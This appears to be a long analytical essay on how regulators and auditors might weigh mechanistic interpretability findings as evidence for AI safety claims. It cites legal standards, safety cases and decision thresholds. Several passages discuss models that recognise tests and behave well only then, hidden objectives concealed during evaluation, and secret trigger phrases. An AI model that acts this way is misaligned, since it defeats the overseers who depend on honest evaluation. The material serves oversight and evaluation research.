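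Mechanistic evidence could still matter indirectly, because the bank's statement that irregular income lowered the score is a causal claim that could be false. But someone can often test such a claim without looking inside the system, by changing the income in the application and running the system again.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Another provision largely exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. The bank could therefore argue that its system is not legally high-risk.

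### Access to activations under the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with them. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of these companies have signed the code.

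The code gives outsiders some access to the inside of a model, though it does not require companies to explain their models mechanistically. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, summarises the relevant appendices. Companies must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is demonstrably about as safe as an earlier one or they cannot find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The evaluators must have adequate access, for example to the model's activations, logits, written reasoning, and gradients (which indicate how small changes inside the network would affect its output).

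An evaluator could use this material to look for a circuit, or ignore it and test only the model's behaviour. The code also leaves room for argument about what counts as adequate. For instance, an evaluator can train a sparse autoencoder with read access to activations, but activation patching requires permission to overwrite them while the model runs. An evaluator with read-only access could report what information is present in a model, but could not test directly whether the model uses it.

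### What outside auditors would examine

Outside auditors could mainly check that a company followed its own procedures. They might confirm that the company did an interpretability analysis before releasing a model, without checking whether the analysis was right.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more demanding kind of audit, in which independent auditors verify companies' safety claims using confidential information. This could include model internals, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor's access would depend on the scope of the audit and how much confidence it is meant to provide.

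Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the first, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors use more confidential information and trust the company's statements less. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

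Several of the proposed rules would affect how much a mechanistic finding is worth as evidence. Auditors could choose their own metrics instead of checking the ones the company selected, which matters because the choice of metric affected Mahale's results more than any other choice he studied. Audit findings would also have explicit conditions and expire automatically if those conditions were no longer met, for example after a model update.

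But freedom to choose methods makes it easier for two auditors to reach different findings. Brundage and colleagues also want a standardised process and reproducible procedures. For interpretability, these aims conflict with that freedom, because nobody has agreed which methods to standardise. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as lacking agreed standards of success.

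Auditors may also be less detached when the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and look urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also recommend an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. These measures protect detachment but would not address an error that the auditor and the company share, such as trusting the same misleading faithfulness score.

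### Where a finding fits in a safety case

An auditor or regulator who receives a mechanistic finding has to decide what it supports. A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence from test results and other records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers often draw them as diagrams so that reviewers can follow each step.

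Suppose a company wants to sell a model that writes software. A simplified, invented safety case might contain these claims:

1. The model will not deliberately put security flaws into customers' code.
2. It did not do so in 10,000 test tasks.
3. It behaves the same way for customers as it does in tests.

The first claim more or less follows from the other two. The records of the test tasks support the second but not the third, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Barez and colleagues cite this kind of deception as a reason why behavioural safety measures are not enough.

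The company might support the third claim by reporting that it found a feature for recognising tests, suppressed it, and saw no change in the model's behaviour. The argument from this finding to the claim has at least four steps, and a reviewer could challenge each.

| Step in the argument | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| The feature stands for recognising tests | It responds to something else that the examples had in common, such as artificial wording |
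| Suppressing it stopped the model from recognising tests | The model has the same information elsewhere |
| A different analyst would have found the same | The result depends on the metric or the random seed |
| The finding holds for the model that customers use | The company trained the model further after the experiment |

If the company is 90% confident in each of the four steps and the doubts are unrelated, it should be only about 66% confident that all four hold (0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66). If a step fails, the third claim might still be true, but this finding would no longer support it.

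### Internal evidence in a system card

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card describing how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, includes an experiment much like the invented one. Researchers identified internal representations that seemed to track whether a situation was a test or otherwise fake. When they suppressed some of these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

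The result counts against the third claim in the example, since it suggests that the model behaved well partly because it detected signs of a test. The company's decision to publish the result is a modest sign of impartiality, because a company looking only for reassurance would have had little reason to do so.

Anthropic's own researchers carried out the experiment, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the company's help because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. More generally, Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods require direct access to weights and activations, but the models that cause the most concern are often proprietary.

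The finding therefore relies mainly on manipulable objectivity, since the researchers changed representations inside the model and its behaviour changed too. This is better evidence than a label on a feature, but it leaves open what the representations stand for. Representing a situation as fake may also make a model more cautious in general. Suppressing those representations could then increase misbehaviour by making the model less cautious, even if it had not represented the situation as a test. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same representations in situations that call for caution but give no reason to suspect a test.

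Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations in a 2025 safety audit of Claude as an example of highly validated interpretability, meaning that there is strong evidence that acting on the findings is useful. A company can have good evidence of this kind even if nobody outside has checked the finding. It can also be right to act before an outside check, because a possible sign of deception justifies further tests even if it later proves to be a false alarm. Using the same finding to argue that a model is safe requires more confidence, because an error would then remove a precaution instead of adding one.

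### What safety engineers criticise

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. One of their criticisms is that, in a published example, the claim that an AI system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

An argument from interpretability evidence could easily have the same fault. A company could put the finding "the deception feature stayed inactive" directly beneath the claim "the model does not deceive users", without showing the steps that connect the two. The reviewer might then not think to ask whether the model can deceive without that feature.

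Feakins and colleagues' broader criticism is that AI safety cases come too late. Researchers mostly write them for finished models and argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where engineers test aircraft engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but careful decisions throughout development, rather than passed tests, make an aircraft safe. A proper safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until people stop using it. Otherwise, it can become "paper safety", a document written merely to approve a decision someone has already made.

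The comparison with aviation is imperfect because an aircraft engineer who strengthens a part knows roughly what the change will do, whereas AI developers, as Barez and colleagues put it, specify how models learn but not what they learn. Records of careful training decisions therefore give less assurance about a language model than records of careful design give about an engine, and developers have more need to inspect the finished model. The criticism does apply to interpretability that companies use only just before a release. Researchers could instead look for the same mechanism at several points in training, when the developer can still change the data or the objective.

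Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the complaint about documents that only confirm a conclusion, but it does not fully remove the worry, because a company that has to argue for safety still has a reason to look harder for favourable evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a long debate about this problem in safety engineering.

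Some of their other points are about convention. For instance, they object to the phrase "national security safety case" because engineers have traditionally kept safety and security apart. A regulator can ignore this objection without much loss, but their objection to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards matters more. In safety-case regulation, the regulator sets a goal and the company must show how its particular system meets it. Requiring every company to submit a circuit with a certain faithfulness score would bring back the problems of procedural objectivity.

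### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A sound safety case does not help much if the person relying on it cannot follow it. Writing a good one used to take so much work that its existence was fair evidence that somebody understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this is no longer true, because companies are under pressure to release models quickly and AI systems can now write documents that seem coherent even if no human understands them.

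Barrett and colleagues therefore propose that others should be able to inspect a decision-maker's understanding. The first of the proposal's two parts is a document called the Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It must show that the argument is coherent and supported by facts, that it agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it does not, and that its simplifications are true enough for the purpose.

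The last requirement uses an idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". Mechanistic explanations contain many of these. "This head copies names" leaves out whatever else the head does, and a circuit leaves out every component below a threshold. Under the proposal, a company would have to list such simplifications and defend them for the decision at hand. A circuit that accounts for 87% of a behaviour may be true enough for deciding where to look for errors, but probably not for ruling out a rare failure, which could come from the other 13%.

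The second part is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and how someone framed it. For each of these, the decision-maker must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement also records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether this matters.

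The five abilities are easy to apply to a mechanistic finding. For example, a regulator who has read that a feature detects when the model is being tested could explain this in her own words, predict how the model will behave if someone suppresses the feature, and name a result that would make her reject the finding. If she can only repeat the company's summary, her approval adds nothing to the company's own.

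Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In the first, an invented robotics company considers letting an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people, and the agent might secretly pursue its own goals. The second is the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher. They report that the method worked in both cases, and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument.

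This evidence is early, because the researchers played the roles themselves and have not yet given anyone their tests of a decision-maker's understanding. They also found that a company buying a frontier model would benefit from having the developer's safety case for that model when it writes its own safety case, but that developers do not currently provide theirs. The invented robotics company could use a case that Google DeepMind researchers had published, but a real buyer would have to explain and challenge claims about a model using only what the developer chose to disclose.

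The tests would measure understanding of an explanation, and a person can understand a false explanation. A regulator who had mastered the company's account of the test-recognition feature could pass every test on it even if the feature responded to artificial wording. Being able to challenge the explanation offers some protection, but only if someone with access to the model is willing to test her challenge with an experiment that the company did not choose.

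## Which kind of objectivity to demand, and for which claims

Before a regulator can challenge a company's explanation, she has to know exactly what it asserts. Suppose a company files the sentence "this feature causes the model to refuse dangerous requests". It reports that the feature is active on 96% of dangerous requests and 3% of harmless ones, and that suppressing it lowers the refusal rate on 500 dangerous requests from 98% to 31%. The company also runs a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. It now wants to switch off the filter and monitor the feature instead. (The filing and its figures are invented.)

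### Four claims in one sentence

Readers could take the company's sentence to assert any of four things.

| Claim | In this filing | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is present | The model has a feature that responds to dangerous requests | The same pattern on requests the company did not choose | Equal activity on harmless requests with similar wording |
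| It causes the behaviour | Changing the feature changes how often the model refuses | Interventions that work in both directions | An effect no larger than that of a random direction |
| It is the whole explanation | The model refuses because of this feature alone | Evidence that no other part contributes | Refusals that continue without the feature |
| No dangerous mechanism exists | Nothing in the model makes it comply with dangerous requests | A search that would have found such a mechanism | One working example |

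If the tests were sound, the company's figures support the first two claims. They count against the third, because the model still refused 31% of the requests. Even if it had refused none, that would not have proved the third claim, since suppressing a feature the model needs to understand any request could also end the refusals. The figures provide almost no evidence about the fourth claim, because a secret phrase that makes the model comply with everything would not have changed them unless it appeared in the 500 requests.

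*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims in a similar way, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. The first rung covers correlations, such as a feature being active when the model refuses. The second covers the effects of interventions across a set of prompts. The third covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, and Joshi and colleagues also place claims of necessity and uniqueness there. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, an intervention that changes refusals in tests does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will withstand a new kind of attack.

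They consider third-rung claims largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for single prompts, because anyone with the weights can rerun a prompt with the feature switched off. But whoever reruns it must still choose what else to hold fixed. For example, disabling the name mover heads in the indirect object circuit barely changed the output, because other heads took over.

### How often papers claim more than their methods show

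Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. Activation patching, for instance, is a second-rung method, while "encodes" and "THE circuit" are third-rung wording. A claim had a gap if its wording ranked higher than its method.

Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had a gap, and 12.4% were two rungs too high. Gaps were most common in circuit discovery papers, which had them in 64% of their claims on average, and least common in applied work, at 35%.

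Claude Opus 4.5 classified the claims for the main results, with human oversight, and seven models, including Opus again, then classified every claim separately. Their agreement on the method's rung was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for any number of raters. On the wording's rung it was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance for substantial agreement. All seven models agreed on the wording's rung for only 34% of claims.

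The result depends heavily on the observer. One model found gaps in 34% of the claims and another in 66%. Opus found gaps in 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt, fewer than it found in an interactive session. The models may also share reading habits, since all learned from texts that include interpretability research.

The rate also depends on the coding rules. Annotators had to ignore hedges such as "may encode" and treat "encodes" as a third-rung word, yet the checklist at the end of the paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a first-rung claim. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could understand the wording, not what the researchers meant or whether their results were right. Without the gaps that rest only on conventional wording, the rate falls to 47%.

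A regulator can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking the company which of the four claims it is making and rejecting any filing without an answer.

### The case for a fixed procedure

1. The regulator cannot tell which of several defensible settings is right.
2. A company that chooses its settings after seeing the results can pick the ones that favour it.
3. If she prescribes the settings in advance, the company cannot do this, and anyone can check whether it complied.
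4. She should therefore accept only findings from a prescribed procedure.

The first premise weakens the conclusion, because someone who cannot tell which settings are right may prescribe the wrong ones. In Mahale's results, for example, the method of replacing activity and the type of corrupted prompt together explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the evaluation metric explained less than 1%. A standards body looking at these figures would probably have standardised the replacement method. That would have lowered the flip rate by only 3 percentage points, far less than standardising the metric would have.

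A defender can reply that the regulator should prescribe the test and leave the search to the company. The company could then find its feature in any way it liked, but would have to show the effect on the regulator's prompts with the regulator's intervention. The regulator could first try the test on networks with and without planted mechanisms and count its errors. This is a good reply for causal claims, but it does not help much with claims that an explanation is complete, because researchers do not agree on how to score completeness.

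### The case for independent agreement

The company's analysts, who produced the finding, want the filter gone and have probably shared the same assumptions for months. An outside team has neither that motive nor those assumptions. If either had produced the finding, the outside team would probably have got a different result, so its agreement is evidence that something else did.

That source could still be an error that both teams share, especially if the outside team has to use the company's own sparse autoencoder.

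A weaker form of the argument still holds even when agreement between teams is uninformative. If two teams with nearly the same tools cannot reach the same result, something about that result depends on the team. Independent agreement is therefore more useful as a minimum requirement than as proof. Requiring it also obliges the company to describe its work fully enough for others to repeat it.

### The case for convergence across methods

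1. Every method sometimes gives false results.
2. Methods that work in different ways tend to fail in different cases.
3. They will therefore seldom give the same false result.
4. When they do agree, the likeliest reason is something in the network.

A critic can accept all this and still ask whether the methods measured the same thing. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) discuss this question in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* for AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants. They point out that several indicators may agree only because they share a bias or a measurement convention. Agreement supports a claim only if someone can explain why each indicator measures the intended property.

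In the refusal example, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activity) might predict refusals, and a patching experiment might change them. The probe supports only the claim that information about refusals is present, so the two results confirm each other less than they seem to. The choice of examples can also bias every method at once. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature labelled "honesty" that could equally be labelled "formality" if the honest texts in the comparison were also the formal ones.

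The remedy is to specify the claim first, choose methods that each test it, and vary the examples as well as the methods. This takes more work than running two convenient analyses, and some claims may have only one suitable method.

### The case for tested expert judgment

Even after all these checks, someone has to decide whether "dangerous requests" is the right name for what the feature detects, and whether the remaining 31% of refusals matter. No existing rule settles these questions, so they require judgment. Researchers can measure how often a person's judgments are right without knowing how the person reaches them. A regulator should therefore prefer a judge whose error rate is known.

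Interpretability experts seem to have no measured rate of accuracy, and planted behaviours may be too easy a test. Experts could also build a record on natural mechanisms by predicting the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. This would work for causal claims, but not for claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, because nobody has a collection of natural models known to be free of them.

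### The filing under each standard

| Standard | What the company would have to provide | What this would catch | What this would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | The change in refusals on 1,000 prompts chosen by the regulator, compared with the change from suppressing 99 random directions | Favourable prompts or metrics; an effect that any direction would have | A fault in the prescribed intervention |
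| Independent agreement | Reports from two outside teams that could change the model's activity and did not see each other's verdicts | Slips, wishful labels and undocumented steps | Errors in a tool that everyone used |
| Convergence | The same effect with a retrained autoencoder and with a direction found without one, on polite as well as rude requests | A feature that depends on the seed, or that responds to rudeness | A backup mechanism that no method looked for |
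| Tested judgment | A verdict from an expert with a published error rate, who reads the evidence before the company's label | A label that is too broad; a poor account of the remaining refusals | Kinds of mechanism that the expert's tests never included |

The regulator can apply the first three standards together to the causal claim with reasonable effort. If the effect appears in her own test, outside teams reproduce it, and it does not depend on one autoencoder, there are few ordinary explanations left other than that the feature affects refusals. An expert would help most with judging whether the feature's label is accurate.

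Claims that nothing dangerous exists require a different kind of evidence, namely how often a search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose that 10% of comparable models contain a hidden mechanism for complying with dangerous requests, that experts find 60% of such mechanisms, and that they never raise false alarms. If a search finds nothing, the probability that the model contains one falls from 10% to 4.3%:

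$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 0.043$$

A second search by people who miss different mechanisms would lower the figure from 4.3% to 1.7%. If they miss the same mechanisms as the first group, it stays at 4.3%, however many of them agree. Replacing the 60% with a measured value would require tests on known cases.

### Relying on behaviour alone

The regulator could also refuse to count mechanistic explanations as evidence. On this view, harm comes from what a model does, which outsiders can observe without access to its weights. Interpretability would then serve only to suggest what to test.

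*The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise tests, takes a similar position. It puts behaviour first among four kinds of audit evidence. An internal sign that a model recognises a test is useful to the audit if it predicts or explains a measured difference in behaviour.

The record of interpretability tools gives this view some support. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. *Pando* (2026) criticizes many tests of such tools because an auditor might have obtained the same information just by asking the model the right questions. Barez and colleagues say the common assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

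A regulator who took this view would have testers attack the model with the filter switched off. The company's finding could still help them, because it suggests that the model may comply with dangerous requests that don't activate the feature. The testers could try wordings that might not activate it, and the model's answers would be the evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioural evidence for claims that a capability is present or that bias stays within certain limits. They reject it for claims that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals such an objective during tests produces the same test results as a model that has none. They mention probes that caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. They also warn that once regulators accept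 simple behavioural tests as sufficient, later rules are likely to copy them, though they present this as plausible rather than proven.

A defender of the behavioural view can reply that mechanistic evidence has the same problem, since a search inside the network that misses a hidden objective leaves the same record as a search of a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu concede that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap. Their table of claims lists mechanistic evidence as "needed" for ruling out hidden objectives, but not as sufficient.

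Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test supports conclusions beyond the test only if it rules out explanations on which the model would pass now and fail later. They direct this at researchers who judge interpretability purely by practical results, but it applies equally to behavioural tests. The argument favours looking inside the model, because an internal experiment can sometimes rule out such an explanation when more behavioural tests of the same kind cannot.

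Relying on behaviour alone therefore seems defensible for showing that a model can do something and for situations that testers can reproduce, but it is too narrow for claims about situations they cannot. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable middle position, in which interpretability counts as evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A regulator could apply these conditions to each claim separately and treat the claims that fail as hypotheses.

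### How American courts judge expert evidence

Judges face a similar problem when they have to decide whether a jury may hear an expert whose field they do not know. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The court listed five considerations for federal judges:

- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
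- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it

The list is flexible, and judges are supposed to examine the method rather than the conclusion. Three of the four demands have counterparts on the list. Controlling standards correspond to the demand for a fixed procedure, review and acceptance correspond to agreement, and error rates correspond to tested judgment. The list does not include the fourth demand, a second method.

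The refusal filing would rely on a causal claim that is testable, and researchers have published the methods behind it. But the error rate is unknown, there is no agreed standard for the work, and researchers agree that interventions reveal effects but disagree about what the effects mean. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in the detection of hidden marks in AI-generated content, a technique that companies already use and legislators have written into regulation.

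Many courts had left the requirements for the jury to weigh instead of applying them strictly, according to the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Since 2023, Rule 702 has therefore stated that whoever offers the expert must show that the requirements are more likely than not met. The amended text, as given in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, also requires the opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method. The official note to the amendment, quoted by the legal news site JD Supra, says that forensic experts should not claim complete certainty if their method is subjective.

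The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has also drafted a Rule 707 for AI output that is not offered as an expert's opinion. An automated feature label might be an example. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. According to the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain the process, judges should usually find that its reliability has not been shown, though validation studies showing a low error rate can overcome this. Judges would also consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system and whether the opposing party had access to it. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee's parent body sent the draft back for further study in June 2026.

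In practice, developers have often been able to vouch for their own systems. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examines criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a commercial program that interprets mixed DNA samples. Courts overwhelmingly refused to order disclosure of the program's workings, whichever standard for expert evidence they applied. In one case, Nebraska's highest court applied *Daubert* and still did not require independent testing of the source code.

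The comparison with courts is also limited because nobody has the job of challenging a finding that a company files with a regulator. In court, the judge decides only whether the jury may hear the evidence, and the other side can then cross-examine the expert and call one of its own. The regulator would have to appoint a critic or be stricter than a judge about what to accept.

### How much evidence is enough

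"More likely than not" is a reasonable threshold if accepting unreliable evidence is about as bad as excluding reliable evidence. The two mistakes are much less equal when the evidence is used to decide whether to switch off a safety filter.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued from such cases that accepting any scientific hypothesis involves a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

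A simple calculation shows how the threshold moves. Let *p* be the probability that the model is safe enough without the filter, *L* the cost of switching the filter off if it is not, and *B* the cost of keeping the filter if it is. Switching it off has the lower expected cost if

$$(1-p)\,L < p\,B, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If *L* is 50 times *B*, the regulator should require a probability above 98%. She might instead use the same finding only to decide whether to order extra tests for a suspected weakness. If missing a real weakness would be 50 times worse than running unnecessary tests, she should order them when the probability of a weakness is above 2%.

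The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that anyone who reports a probability has to accept the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure.

Douglas gave a more concrete answer in 2000. She described pathologists who disagreed about which rat livers showed tumours in studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Researchers have to choose whether to risk overstating or understating the danger before they can calculate a probability.

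The refusal filing involves the same kind of choice. Some answers begin with a refusal and then give partial help, and an analyst who reports a refusal rate has already decided how to count them. If the company counts them as refusals rather than compliance, the model looks safer without the filter.

This does not let analysts believe whatever is convenient. How much the filter costs a company, for example, does not affect how safe the model is.

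Mukundan and colleagues likewise separate how well the evidence supports a claim from how severe the consequences of relying on it would be. When the evidence leaves a range of possibilities, they suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified across the whole range. Suppose different ways of counting put the model's refusal rate without the filter anywhere between 90% and 98%. If the company could safely switch off the filter at 98% but not at 90%, it should keep the filter until better evidence narrows the range.

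### Who should set the threshold

The developer is badly placed to choose the threshold because it pays for the filter but bears only part of the harm if the model fails. If it would bear a tenth of that harm, a wrong approval would be five times as bad for the company as keeping the filter, instead of 50 times, and the same formula would give a threshold of 83%. Even an honest company could therefore settle for too little evidence.

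A regulator is tempted the other way, because people blame officials more readily for harm they allowed than for useful products they delayed. She also knows less about the drawbacks. The users whose harmless requests the filter blocks may have no say in the decision.

Dividing the work would reduce both problems. Before the developer files its evidence, the regulator could publish how she weighs the two mistakes, within limits set by elected politicians, and users and companies could comment. Independent experts would then estimate the probability. The developer would supply the evidence and could dispute the estimate, but would not decide what evidence was enough.

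Mahale's filing test leaves open how much disagreement to tolerate, and that limit is to be set in a similar way. He fixed three possible values, 5%, 10% and 20%, before he saw the results. But a regulator cannot calculate the limit from the costs alone, because it concerns disagreement between settings.

Setting a final threshold is also not enough if the company makes all the earlier choices. It should have to either state before testing how it will count partial refusals or report the results both ways.

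Interpretability evidence will not meet some thresholds. Barrett and colleagues note that moving from everyday reliability to the very high reliability of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence, and interpretability cannot provide anything comparable for the claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Instead of lowering her threshold, the regulator can approve the model on condition that the company keeps the filter.
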